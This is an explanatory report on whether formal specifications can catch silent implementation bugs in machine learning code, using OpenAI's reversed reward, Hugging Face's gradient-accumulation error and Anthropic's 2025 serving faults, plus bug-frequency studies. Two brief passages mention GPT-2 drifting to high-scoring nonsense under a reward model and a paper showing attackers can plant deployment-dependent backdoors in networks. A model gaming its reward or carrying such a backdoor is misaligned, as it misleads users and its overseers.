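# Can formal specification catch the implementation bugs of production machine learning code?

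## What a formal specification of machine learning code is

A formal specification is an exact statement of what a program must do, written so that a machine can check the program against it. A specification for a sorting routine requires that the output be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a routine that always returns an empty list would pass. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. People often write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, which is software where a person or an AI model writes the proof and a small trusted program checks each step.

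Formal methods have had their best-known successes outside machine learning. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, names the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert compiler as "islands of success" in a field with little practical impact overall. Machine learning code is a newer target. It is also an awkward one because a programmer often cannot tell from the output whether the program is right.

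### Training and serving a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training is a loop that sets them. On each pass the program reads a batch of data, which for a language model is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It runs the batch through the network, the forward pass, and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's predictions were from the data. It then works backward through the same computation to get the gradient: for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An update rule, the optimizer, uses the gradient to adjust the weights. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, write one step as

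θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ), sₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, Bₜ for the batch, L for the loss and sₜ for whatever the optimizer remembers from earlier steps.

The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a file from which a crashed run can resume. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released a checkpoint for every 100 training steps of a language model with 1.61 billion weights. When training ends, engineers export the final weights to a serving engine, a separate program that answers users' requests using only forward passes.

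The user's own script contains very little of this. It calls a framework such as PyTorch, which supplies ready-made layers and optimizers and computes gradients automatically. For a large model, a distributed training library such as Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed spreads the work over many GPUs. The library can give each GPU a different part of the batch (data parallelism), a slice of each layer (tensor parallelism) or a run of consecutive layers (pipeline parallelism), and it has to add the communication that combines their work. A compiler may then rewrite the computation to run faster. Kernels, small programs that run on the GPU, do the arithmetic, and they rely on the drivers and hardware below them.

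Different teams write these layers and release them on their own schedules. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's system for checking training runs, points out that a part that passes its own tests can still fail in a particular run, because the fault appears only in combination with another team's part.

### Why bugs hide in this code

Silent bugs give wrong results without a crash or an error message. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal test can reliably catch them all.

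Machine learning code is hard to check partly because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A tester can work out a few payslips by hand to check a payroll program, but nobody can work out the right weights of a network by hand, since finding them is what the program is for. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, describes deep learning code as a numerical program whose correct output is unknown. Software testers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being any means of telling a right output from a wrong one. A disappointing result can also have many causes other than a bug. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, observe that a wrong gradient can make learning stall, but so can noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability, and these are common enough that developers tend to blame one of them.

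A network with a broken part also usually still learns something, because the optimizer lowers the loss with whatever weights it can update. Gwardys's examples include a layer that the code never calls, and an optimizer created before the script replaces the network's final layer, so that the new layer is never updated. Both models train, but worse than they should. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the code is correct. As Wen and colleagues put it, the loss curve shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives. If the data pipeline supplies the wrong tokens, the loss still falls as the model learns them.

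Computers also keep a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the rounded sum, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another example from the article, adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in shuffled orders produces 102 different totals, all tiny. GPUs add long lists in parallel, in an order that can depend on the GPU model and the batch size. Repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data and the same GPU normally gives exactly the same bits, but changing the batch size may change the result. These differences can also grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing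 a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

Two correct runs can therefore disagree, so a disagreement alone is weak evidence of a bug. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this undermines the obvious way to test distributed training, comparing it with the same training on one device. For the largest models, the single-device run is infeasible anyway.

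Engineers can remove the variation with some loss of speed. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition, so that anyone can replay a training step on a different kind of processor and get identical bits. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order in serving kernels reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%, and cites DeepSeek-V4 as a leading model whose whole training stack is deterministic. Repeatable results make exact comparison possible, but code with a bug can still produce the same wrong result every time.

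### Five kinds of specification

The weakest kind of specification in common use concerns **tensor shapes**. A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape is the list of its dimensions. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) gives the example of a function that stacks matrices B, C and B vertically and multiplies the stack by A. If B has b rows and C has c, the stack has 2b + c rows, so A must have exactly 2b + c columns, and B and C must be equally wide. A type checker can verify these conditions for every b and c before the program runs. This is useful because one mismatch can stop a long training run midway and waste the resources already used, as *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors* (2021) describes. But a shape check does not check the values in a tensor. A function that returns zeros in the right shape passes, and so does one that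 mixes up the batch axis and the time axis when both have length 32.

An **invariant** is a condition that must hold at a given point in every correct run. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from tensor parallelism, where the library slices the big layers across GPUs but keeps a whole copy of some small layers on each GPU. Those copies must stay equal. If they differ, something is wrong, and this can be detected without knowing the correct weights. The invariant must exclude the divided layers, because their slices are supposed to differ and checking them for equality would raise constant false alarms. Checking that the copies are equal also cannot detect an error that affects all of them identically. Some invariants relate two runs. For instance, replacing one example in a batch should not change the model's outputs for the others.

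**Agreement with a reference** closes some of that gap by specifying the value itself. A reference is a trusted, independent source of the right answer, and which source to use depends on the part of the run. For the data pipeline, Wen and colleagues compare the tokens with those that the model's official chat template and tokenizer produce. For a resumed run, they compare each GPU's state with its state at the save, bit for bit. For gradients, they compare against a separate implementation of the same model and accept differences up to a bound above measured noise, because rounding rules out exact agreement. They note that if the framework runs the same model code as the reference, the check misses any bug in that code. The check also covers only the inputs that somebody ran, which is why *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) classifies such comparisons as empirical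 rather than formal evidence.

**Equivalence for all inputs** removes the restriction to tested cases. Let f be the model as its developers wrote it, for a single imaginary device, and g the version spread over many GPUs. Lu and colleagues require that g(x) = f(x) for every x. For example, suppose f computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and g computes each product on a separate GPU and then adds the two. The formulas match for all values. If a bug drops the final addition, each GPU is left with one product. The formulas then no longer match, and algebra shows this without a test input. Lu and colleagues' system, TrainVerify, passes equations like these to a solver, a program that tries either to prove that an equation always holds or to find a counterexample. TrainVerify treats the numbers as exact, so rounding differences don't affect the comparison, but it can't detect rounding bugs either. The specification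 is still another program, so if f has the wrong loss, g can match it exactly and contain the same mistake.

A **full mathematical theorem** does without the second program and defines correctness in terms of the mathematics. Selsam, Liang and Dill built a small training system, Certigrad, in the proof assistant Lean and proved a theorem of this form:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the network, θ its weights, and X the values it computes, some of which involve random draws. The left side is the average of the gradients that the program produces, and the right side is the true gradient of the average loss. Because of the random draws, any single gradient is only an estimate, and the theorem is that the estimates are right on average. George and colleagues proved a related result, that TorchLean's backward pass computes the true derivative for any supported network whose individual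 operations have correct derivative rules.

### Proof and testing

Proof by a type checker is the usual way to check shapes, and proof is the only way to establish equivalence for all inputs or a theorem about a program. Tools for training runs mostly check invariants and agreement with a reference by running the code, though invariants can also be proved. GPUVerify, which Donaldson worked on for years, proves that no two threads of a GPU kernel access the same memory location in an unsafe order. Only proof covers every input. Donaldson repeats Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A function that takes a thousand 16-bit numbers, for example, has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and a test suite can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

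One advantage of testing is that it runs the actual program. A proof concerns a mathematical description of the program, and it holds only if the trusted base, everything the proof assumes without checking, is sound. For Certigrad, that includes a list of mathematical axioms and Eigen, the library that does its matrix arithmetic. Selsam and colleagues warn that one false axiom could in principle allow a proof of anything. George and colleagues worry that someone could prove a property of one object while the deployed system runs another. Lu and colleagues judge it impractical to verify the entire training stack, parts of which depend on opaque code from hardware vendors. A proof about how work is divided among GPUs therefore won't catch a faulty kernel, but a crude numerical comparison on the actual machines might.

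Proof also leaves the specification gap, the difference between what a specification says and what its writers needed. A proof checker will reject a bad proof, but as Donaldson stresses, it cannot catch a mistake in the statement being proved. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed people who do this work, and 11 of the 29 whose answers they analysed said verification needs well-defined requirements to be feasible or useful. Much of machine learning code has fairly well-defined requirements. A gradient, for example, has a textbook definition. Donaldson chose language model serving as a target partly because its specification is unusually clean for so large a system. The next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens.

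### Correct code and well-behaved models

That definition doesn't cover whether the next token is true, useful or safe. Code can compute what its developers intended and still produce a network that behaves badly. For example, if a bank trains a network on records of biased lending decisions, the network will learn the bias even if every line of the training code meets its specification, because the developers specified that the network should fit the records.

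A separate field, neural network verification, tries to prove properties of the trained network itself, for instance that small changes to an image never change the label a classifier gives it. Specifications are much harder to obtain there. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that it may be unclear what correctness even means for a network, and that if we had a precise definition, we would probably not need the network. One can define a fair lending network as one that doesn't use sensitive features, but few people would accept that as a full account of a good lending decision.

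The two questions are connected in one way, because guarantees about a network's behaviour depend on correct code. A proof about a network is usually a proof about its idealised mathematics, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that the deployed version can behave so differently that an attacker can plant a backdoor that depends on the deployment environment. Code can be correct without any guarantee about the network's behaviour, and formal specification of machine learning code addresses only whether the code is correct.

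### Three senses of scale

When people say that a verification method scales, or fails to, they can mean quite different things.

One question is how large a system formal verification can handle. Lu and colleagues verified training plans for models of up to 671 billion parameters, but a parameter count doesn't measure how much code a proof covers. Traditional software verification usually measures size in lines of code, and by that measure proofs have taken a lot of work. Donaldson reports that the seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof.

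A method's reach is the share of real bugs on which it can give any verdict. Measurements of it depend heavily on who picks the bugs. Gwardys's library of quick checks detected 78% of the bugs that Gwardys injected into 191 unfamiliar models. But only 3 of 18 real silent training errors that other researchers had collected were of a kind the library could have tested for.

The last is the work of keeping specifications current as the code changes. Adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of re-verification. The practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed described proof maintenance as a major barrier without mature solutions, and one said it helps if the software does not change daily. Machine learning frameworks are close to the worst case for maintenance. Jiang and colleagues consider it impractical for developers to write and maintain invariants by hand, because new APIs,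 architectures and algorithms arrive too fast.

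## Three incidents caused by implementation bugs

OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic have each published an account of silent bugs in their own code. The accounts give enough detail to identify which property the code broke and to consider whether anyone could have been expected to write it down beforehand. In one case, several people had already written the property down, and there was a test for it.

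### OpenAI's reversed reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on people's opinions of its writing. In one task, the model read a short book excerpt and wrote the next 24 tokens. Paid labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how much labellers would like a text. They then trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote continuations, the program scored each one, and the optimizer adjusted the weights to make high-scoring text more likely.

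If the score is the reward alone, training drifts towards nonsense that happens to score well. In one such run GPT-2 continued an excerpt with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To keep the text natural, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the excerpt, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability of y under the model in training, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made y much more likely than it was originally, the logarithm is large and R falls. The term is called the KL penalty because the average of that logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

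The bug was introduced in a refactor, a rewrite of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, and it flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a flipped reward normally leads to gibberish. Here the refactor had reversed the KL penalty as well, so the model learned to write natural English that would get the worst possible rating.

The paper doesn't print the faulty code, but the two sign flips probably overlapped. Flipping the sign of all of R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for moving away from ordinary text. Flipping the penalty once more gives −r − β log(π/ρ), which favours natural text with a low reward, the behaviour the paper describes.

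The labellers' instructions made the outcome worse. They told labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if its attitude was positive. Because the reward was flipped, the model was trained towards the text this rule was meant to prevent, and it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocuous the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem when the run had finished. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the work, suggests a remedy from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. A similar mechanism could have let a labeller stop the training run.

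This bug would also have been easy to catch before training. The property to check is the formula for R, or just two of its consequences: R must rise when only r rises, and R must fall when only π(y|x) rises. A programmer can check both consequences with a few made-up numbers and no trained model. Because the bug came from a refactor, the old code could have served as a reference. If the flipped formula above is right, the old and new outputs differed by 2r, so almost any input would have exposed the bug.

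Some other kinds of specification would not have helped. The tensors had the right shapes, and any copies of a weight on different GPUs would have stayed equal, whereas they diverged in a well-known fault in the training of the language model BLOOM. A theorem like Certigrad's could also have held, because a program can compute the exact gradient of the wrong objective.

Writing the formula down correctly is a separate difficulty. The same paper gives the reward model's training loss as the average log-probability of the labeller's choice, without a minus sign. Since training minimises a loss, following this formula literally would train the reward model to predict that labellers prefer the responses they rejected. The error is almost certainly in the paper and not in the code, since the reward model worked, but a specification copied from the paper would have the wrong sign.

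### The gradient accumulation error

A large batch needs a lot of GPU memory. The usual workaround is gradient accumulation, in which the program splits the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients, and then updates the weights once. Apart from rounding, the update should match the one from processing the whole batch at once.

In language model training, the loss of a batch is normally the average loss per token. Suppose a batch consists of two micro-batches, one with 2 tokens and a total loss of 4, the other with 8 tokens and a total loss of 8. The loss per token is (4 + 8) / (2 + 8) = 1.2. The faulty code first averaged the loss within each micro-batch, which gives 4/2 = 2 and 8/8 = 1. It then averaged those two means to get 1.5.

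The gradient is wrong in the same way. Each token should have a weight of 1/10 in the update. In the faulty version a token in the short micro-batch has a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and a token in the long one has 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. Tokens in the short micro-batch therefore count four times as much as the others. In general, for G micro-batches with total losses Sᵢ and token counts mᵢ, the code computed

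(1/G) Σ (Sᵢ / mᵢ) where it should have computed (Σ Sᵢ) / (Σ mᵢ).

The two agree when all the token counts are equal, but texts differ in length, so in practice the counts usually differ too.

The error became widely known in October 2024 through *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024). The Hans run Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning language models (training them further on new data). A user, Benjamin Marie, had noticed that runs with gradient accumulation ended with a higher loss than runs without it. The Hans reproduced this with 16 examples per update, processed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 at a time. The more pieces they split the batch into, the higher the loss.

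A popular explanation was rounding error, since accumulation changes the order of the additions. But other researchers had found that adding the gradients at higher precision made no difference. When the Hans then removed the division by the token count, all the loss curves coincided, so the fault had to be in the denominator.

They also measured how far the error moved the final weights, using a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that people often train in place of the whole model. Rounding alone moved the weights 0.0068 from the full-batch result. With the faulty average, the distance was between 0.0196 and 0.0286, and it grew with the number of micro-batches. That is only about three to four times the distance from rounding alone, so a comparison with a generous tolerance would have missed the bug.

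The Hans sketch a proof, for a small case, that the faulty loss is always higher than the true loss. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of its length, which isn't true in general. If the 2-token micro-batch has a total loss of 1 and the 8-token one has a total loss of 16, the faulty average is 1.25, which is lower than the true loss per token of 1.7. If both micro-batches have the same mean loss, the faulty and true losses are equal, but the gradient is still weighted incorrectly. Comparing gradients is therefore a better check than comparing losses.

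The cause was a mismatch between two pieces of code that were each reasonable on their own. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), every model in the company's transformers library has a default loss function, which receives one micro-batch at a time without the token counts of the others. The Trainer, the library's ready-made training loop, used this function anyway. Hugging Face changed the function to sum the losses and divide by a total token count that the Trainer supplies, and shipped a fix in under 24 hours.

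### People had already written the property down

The Hans say the error was first discovered in 2021. Some time later, a user of the transformers library wrote, almost as a specification, in the library's GitHub issue *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation* that two accumulation steps with a batch size of 1 should give the same gradient as one step with a batch size of 2. The user's example had texts of 11 and 101 tokens. Nothing predicts the first token of a text, so these have 10 and 100 tokens to learn from, and each token of the short text gets ten times the weight of a token in the long one.

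The maintainers agreed with the description but objected that changing the loss in every model would break other people's code. One pointed out that the Trainer already had tests for this equality. A bot eventually marked the issue as stale.

An old version of the test file for Hugging Face's Trainer did contain such a test. It trained a model once with batches of eight and once with batches of four and two accumulation steps, and required the same final weights. This was the right property to check, but the test used only data on which the bug has no effect. The model was a straight line with two weights, fitted to pairs of numbers. Each example had one number to predict, so all micro-batches had the same count, and the average of their averages was correct.

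This bug is very well suited to proof. A solver that treats the token counts as unknowns would immediately find that the two formulas are not equal, and could return 2 and 8 as a counterexample. A test with texts of different lengths would also have caught the bug, but someone has to think of that case, and the people who wrote this test didn't think of it.

The fix didn't completely solve the problem either. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), a walk-through by one of the Hugging Face engineers involved, shows that the same error comes back when several GPUs share a batch, because no GPU has the token counts of the others. The GPUs can avoid the error by exchanging their counts, but this takes extra time. The engineer recommends the exchange to anyone who wants exact results, but considers the results without it close enough to leave the choice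 to the user.

In May 2026 the library's developers found that the total count was too high for language models and corrected it in transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*. In June 2026 a user reported on GitHub that the original property still failed whenever label smoothing, which discourages a model from being too certain, was on. With eight accumulation steps, the gradients were about nine times too large. The 2024 fix had changed the main Trainer file but missed a second file, where the code for label smoothing computes its own average.

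In a Hacker News discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training*, one commenter called the old behaviour a feature rather than a bug, because it gave every example equal weight, while the fix gives every token equal weight. Weighting examples equally is a legitimate choice, but the old code did so only when each micro-batch held a single example. When the whole batch was processed at once, it weighted tokens equally, and when it was split into micro-batches of several examples, it did neither. The weighting therefore depended on how much memory the user's GPU had, which nobody would choose. Still, the commenter was right that the property does not determine which weighting to use. A Trainer that weighted examples equally in every configuration would also satisfy it, so anyone who wants tokens weighted equally has to specify that as well.

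### Anthropic's serving faults

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three overlapping bugs. The bugs were in the software that connects the models to their users, not in the models themselves. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

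**Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balances load between servers caused many more short requests to be misrouted, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so after one request had gone to a wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

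The rule that short requests go to servers configured for them is easy to state, and whoever wrote the routing code presumably had it in mind. But it is a rule about a fleet of servers, not about any computation a model performs. Anthropic also doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests, so it's hard to say what else went wrong after a request arrived.

**Corrupted output.** On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

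This bug violated agreement with a reference, which requires the probabilities on the server to match those that the model's weights define. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These should catch the same symptom if it recurs, but they are a heuristic, since some users do want Thai in an English answer.

**Dropped tokens.** Claude computes a probability for every possible next token, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one of those at random. Finding the most probable tokens requires sorting, which is slow when the probabilities are spread over many chips, so on TPUs Anthropic used a faster operation called approximate top-k. It finds the k most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable of those, where mistakes hardly matter.

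In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens highest, which could cause the top token to be dropped. Engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 (Anthropic also gives the 25th) they deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

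The workaround had been hiding a different bug. Approximate top-k, as compiled by XLA, sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user complaints consistent with the bug. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there. It then switched to an exact top-k, whose performance penalty turned out to be much smaller than it had once been.

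The property again fits in one line: the most probable token must be among the tokens that top-k returns. Anthropic's engineers could have written it down, because they had seen it violated eight months earlier.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model by hand, and gives the change to a small group of users first. These checks did not catch the bugs. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score. Benchmark scores are also noisy. Initially, 0.8% of requests were misrouted, so even if all of them had failed, a benchmark score would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

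Evaluations run before a release also cannot catch a fault that a later change to load balancing makes worse. Anthropic has said that it has developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and that it will now run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

So users had to detect the faults, and their reports were confusing. Each fault had its own symptoms and occurred at a different rate on each platform, and many people saw no problem. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), records that on 12 September the company reported mitigations for every cause it had found, and that it closed the incident on 17 September.

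Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more changes that made Claude's answers worse, this time in Claude Code and related products. One change contained a bug. When a session had been idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money, but it went on deleting it at every turn. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The requirement to delete only once is easy to specify. The other two changes worked as intended, so there was no implementation bug for a specification to catch. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other added an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to make the model worse at programming.

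### One line of algebra and a chain of systems

OpenAI's flipped sign and Hugging Face's wrong denominator each violated an equation between quantities that appear close together in one program. A programmer can check such an equation without a GPU, either by testing it on a few numbers or by giving it to a solver.

Anthropic's overall standard is also short. Users should get answers of the same quality whichever chip serves them. "The same quality" is too vague to prove anything about, but Donaldson's definition of the next token as a function of the weights and the preceding tokens is exact enough and could replace it. This property is hard to prove because it depends on several systems. The router has to choose the right kind of server, the server has to have the right configuration, and the compiler has to translate the sampling code faithfully for that chip and batch size. A proof about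 the sampling code assumes that the compiler is correct, unless somebody has proved that too, and it doesn't cover the router. Even an ordinary test could easily have run on the wrong hardware. When Anthropic's engineers isolated the top-k bug in a few lines of code, those lines gave the correct result on a CPU.

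## How often each kind of bug occurs in real machine learning systems

The three cases that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic chose to write about can't show how common such bugs are. Researchers have tried to measure that by sorting bug reports, mostly from GitHub, by symptom and cause. Their results differ widely, and much of the difference comes from which reports each team kept.

### Early studies of deep learning frameworks

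Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, collected 250 fixed bugs from each of the frameworks TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. They searched for pull requests (proposed code changes) that maintainers accepted between June 2018 and October 2021, with a word like "fix" or "error" in the title or tags. They read 1,250 of these by hand to arrive at the 1,000 bugs. Of those bugs, 514 caused a crash, 188 stopped the framework from installing, and 243 made it behave wrongly without crashing. Most of the remaining 55 either had no symptom that the researchers could identify or only made the program slow.

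Their data also show which causes tend to be silent:

| Cause | Bugs | Crashes | Wrong behaviour without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectly implemented algorithm | 152 | 94 | 40 |
| Wrong data type | 142 | 95 | 32 |
| Misconfiguration | 134 | 8 | 3 |
| Wrong tensor shape | 122 | 80 | 39 |
| Misuse of another function | 118 | 60 | 36 |
| Incompatible hardware or operating system | 86 | 49 | 8 |
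| Faulty error handling | 55 | 32 | 23 |
| Wrong or missing assignment | 53 | 27 | 22 |
| Numerical mistake | 34 | 11 | 21 |
| All other causes | 104 | 58 | 19 |

No single cause accounts for most of the silent bugs. About a third of the shape bugs didn't crash the program. In one of them, a PyTorch convolution layer added padding along the wrong dimensions and produced wrong numbers. Shape and type bugs together make up 71 of the 243 silent bugs, so even the weakest kind of specification might catch a fair number of them, but only those where the shape or type itself comes out wrong.

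Numerical mistakes are rare but usually silent. They include overflow, division by zero, and simple slips such as an MXNet bug that swapped plus and minus, much like OpenAI's reversed reward. Misconfiguration, by contrast, nearly always stops the installation. The 24.3% is slightly too high as a measure of wrong computation, since 13 of the 243 bugs only put the wrong text in an error message.

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) looked only for silent bugs in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*. They started with 1,168 closed GitHub issues that were labeled as bugs and concerned Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface. Three reviewers independently selected issues that described real, reproducible bugs that did not stop the program and that the developers had fixed. After the reviewers settled their disagreements, 77 issues remained. In one, a user trained a small model to 100%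 accuracy, saved it, reloaded it immediately and got 50%.

That is 6.6% of the issues, far below Chen and colleagues' figure, but the denominators are different. The 1,168 issues include users' own mistakes and problems nobody could reproduce, whereas all 1,000 bugs in Chen and colleagues' study had an accepted fix.

Both studies cover bugs inside frameworks. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova and colleagues, 2019) classifies faults in deep learning systems more broadly, including the programs that people write with a framework. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), Humbatova and colleagues analysed 1,059 GitHub issues and Stack Overflow posts, interviewed 20 developers, and checked the result with a survey of 21 more. The taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five categories.

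The fault counts from the interviews and the online posts were quite different. A wrong tensor shape came up 21 times online and 5 times in interviews, while missing data preprocessing came up 11 times online and 22 times in interviews. Faults in the training process came up only in interviews, which the researchers had expected because a developer can't usually solve such a problem by posting a question. This is a reason to distrust every count based on GitHub, since a developer whose model learns a little worse than it should has no error message to paste into a report, as one with a shape error does.

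### Software for training and serving language models

Two 2025 studies of the same three distributed training frameworks, DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, used nearly opposite rules to select bugs. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers 308 bugs and includes only closed reports with a link to an accepted code change. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality and failed builds. Some of the incorrect functionality was silent. In one Colossal-AI bug, the data loader kept supplying the same prompts.

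*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) excludes reports with a linked code change and any others whose solution lay inside the framework, which leaves 849 problems that users mostly had to solve on their own side. About a quarter (24.7%) arose while installing or importing the software, and another 9.3% while setting up communication between devices. Changing versions or dependencies solved 37% of the problems. A specification of what training should compute does not help when a firewall blocks traffic between GPUs, so almost any formal method would catch very few of the problems in this sample.

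For TrainVerify, Lu and colleagues counted only parallelization bugs, in which the code divides work among devices incorrectly. They searched the commit logs (records of code changes) and GitHub issues of Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler, a framework that automatically determines how to divide a model.

| Cause | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed | nnScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong transformation of an operation | 16 | 18 | 19 |
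| Wrong scheduling | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong communication | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| All parallelization bugs | 26 | 28 | 25 |

The columns add up to more than the totals because some bugs have more than one cause. About two thirds of the 79 bugs involve an operation that the framework split or rewrote incorrectly, for instance by treating slices of a tensor as full copies when it averaged the loss. These figures don't give the share of all bugs that are parallelization bugs, but they do show that an issue tracker can leave out many bugs. Yu and colleagues found only 9 bugs of any kind in Megatron-LM, whereas Lu and colleagues found 26 parallelization bugs, probably because they also read the commit logs.

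*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 929 bugs from five serving engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM. The bugs come from random samples of closed bug reports up to December 2024, excluding reports that turned out to be users' mistakes. Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms and unexpected output 13%.

Liu and colleagues classify only 1% of the bugs as silent errors, a term they reserve for hidden faults such as a tool that converts a broken model file without a warning. If unexpected output also counts, the silent share is about 14%, though not all of these bugs are hard to notice. In 102 of them the engine produced the wrong tokens, and in 37 of those the text was garbled.

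The most common single cause was an incorrectly implemented algorithm (184 cases), ahead of incompatibility with a particular chip or other backend (138) and misconfiguration (105). Liu and colleagues recommend formal specification checking, unit tests and run-time checks because the faults in the engines' functions were so varied. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites another analysis, of vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers library, in which most bugs had escaped the existing tests, often because the test cases were inadequate. Hugging Face's test missed the gradient accumulation error for the same reason.

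Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, studied only silent errors, in vLLM and another serving engine, SGLang. They searched bug reports for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", checked the results by hand and found 90 errors, of which they analysed the 70 in closed reports. They put 30.6% of the causes in the engine's general machinery, 25.5% in the code or settings for a particular model, 24.5% in kernels and 19.4% in numerical precision. (These percentages fit 98 labels better than 70 bugs, so some bugs probably have several causes.)

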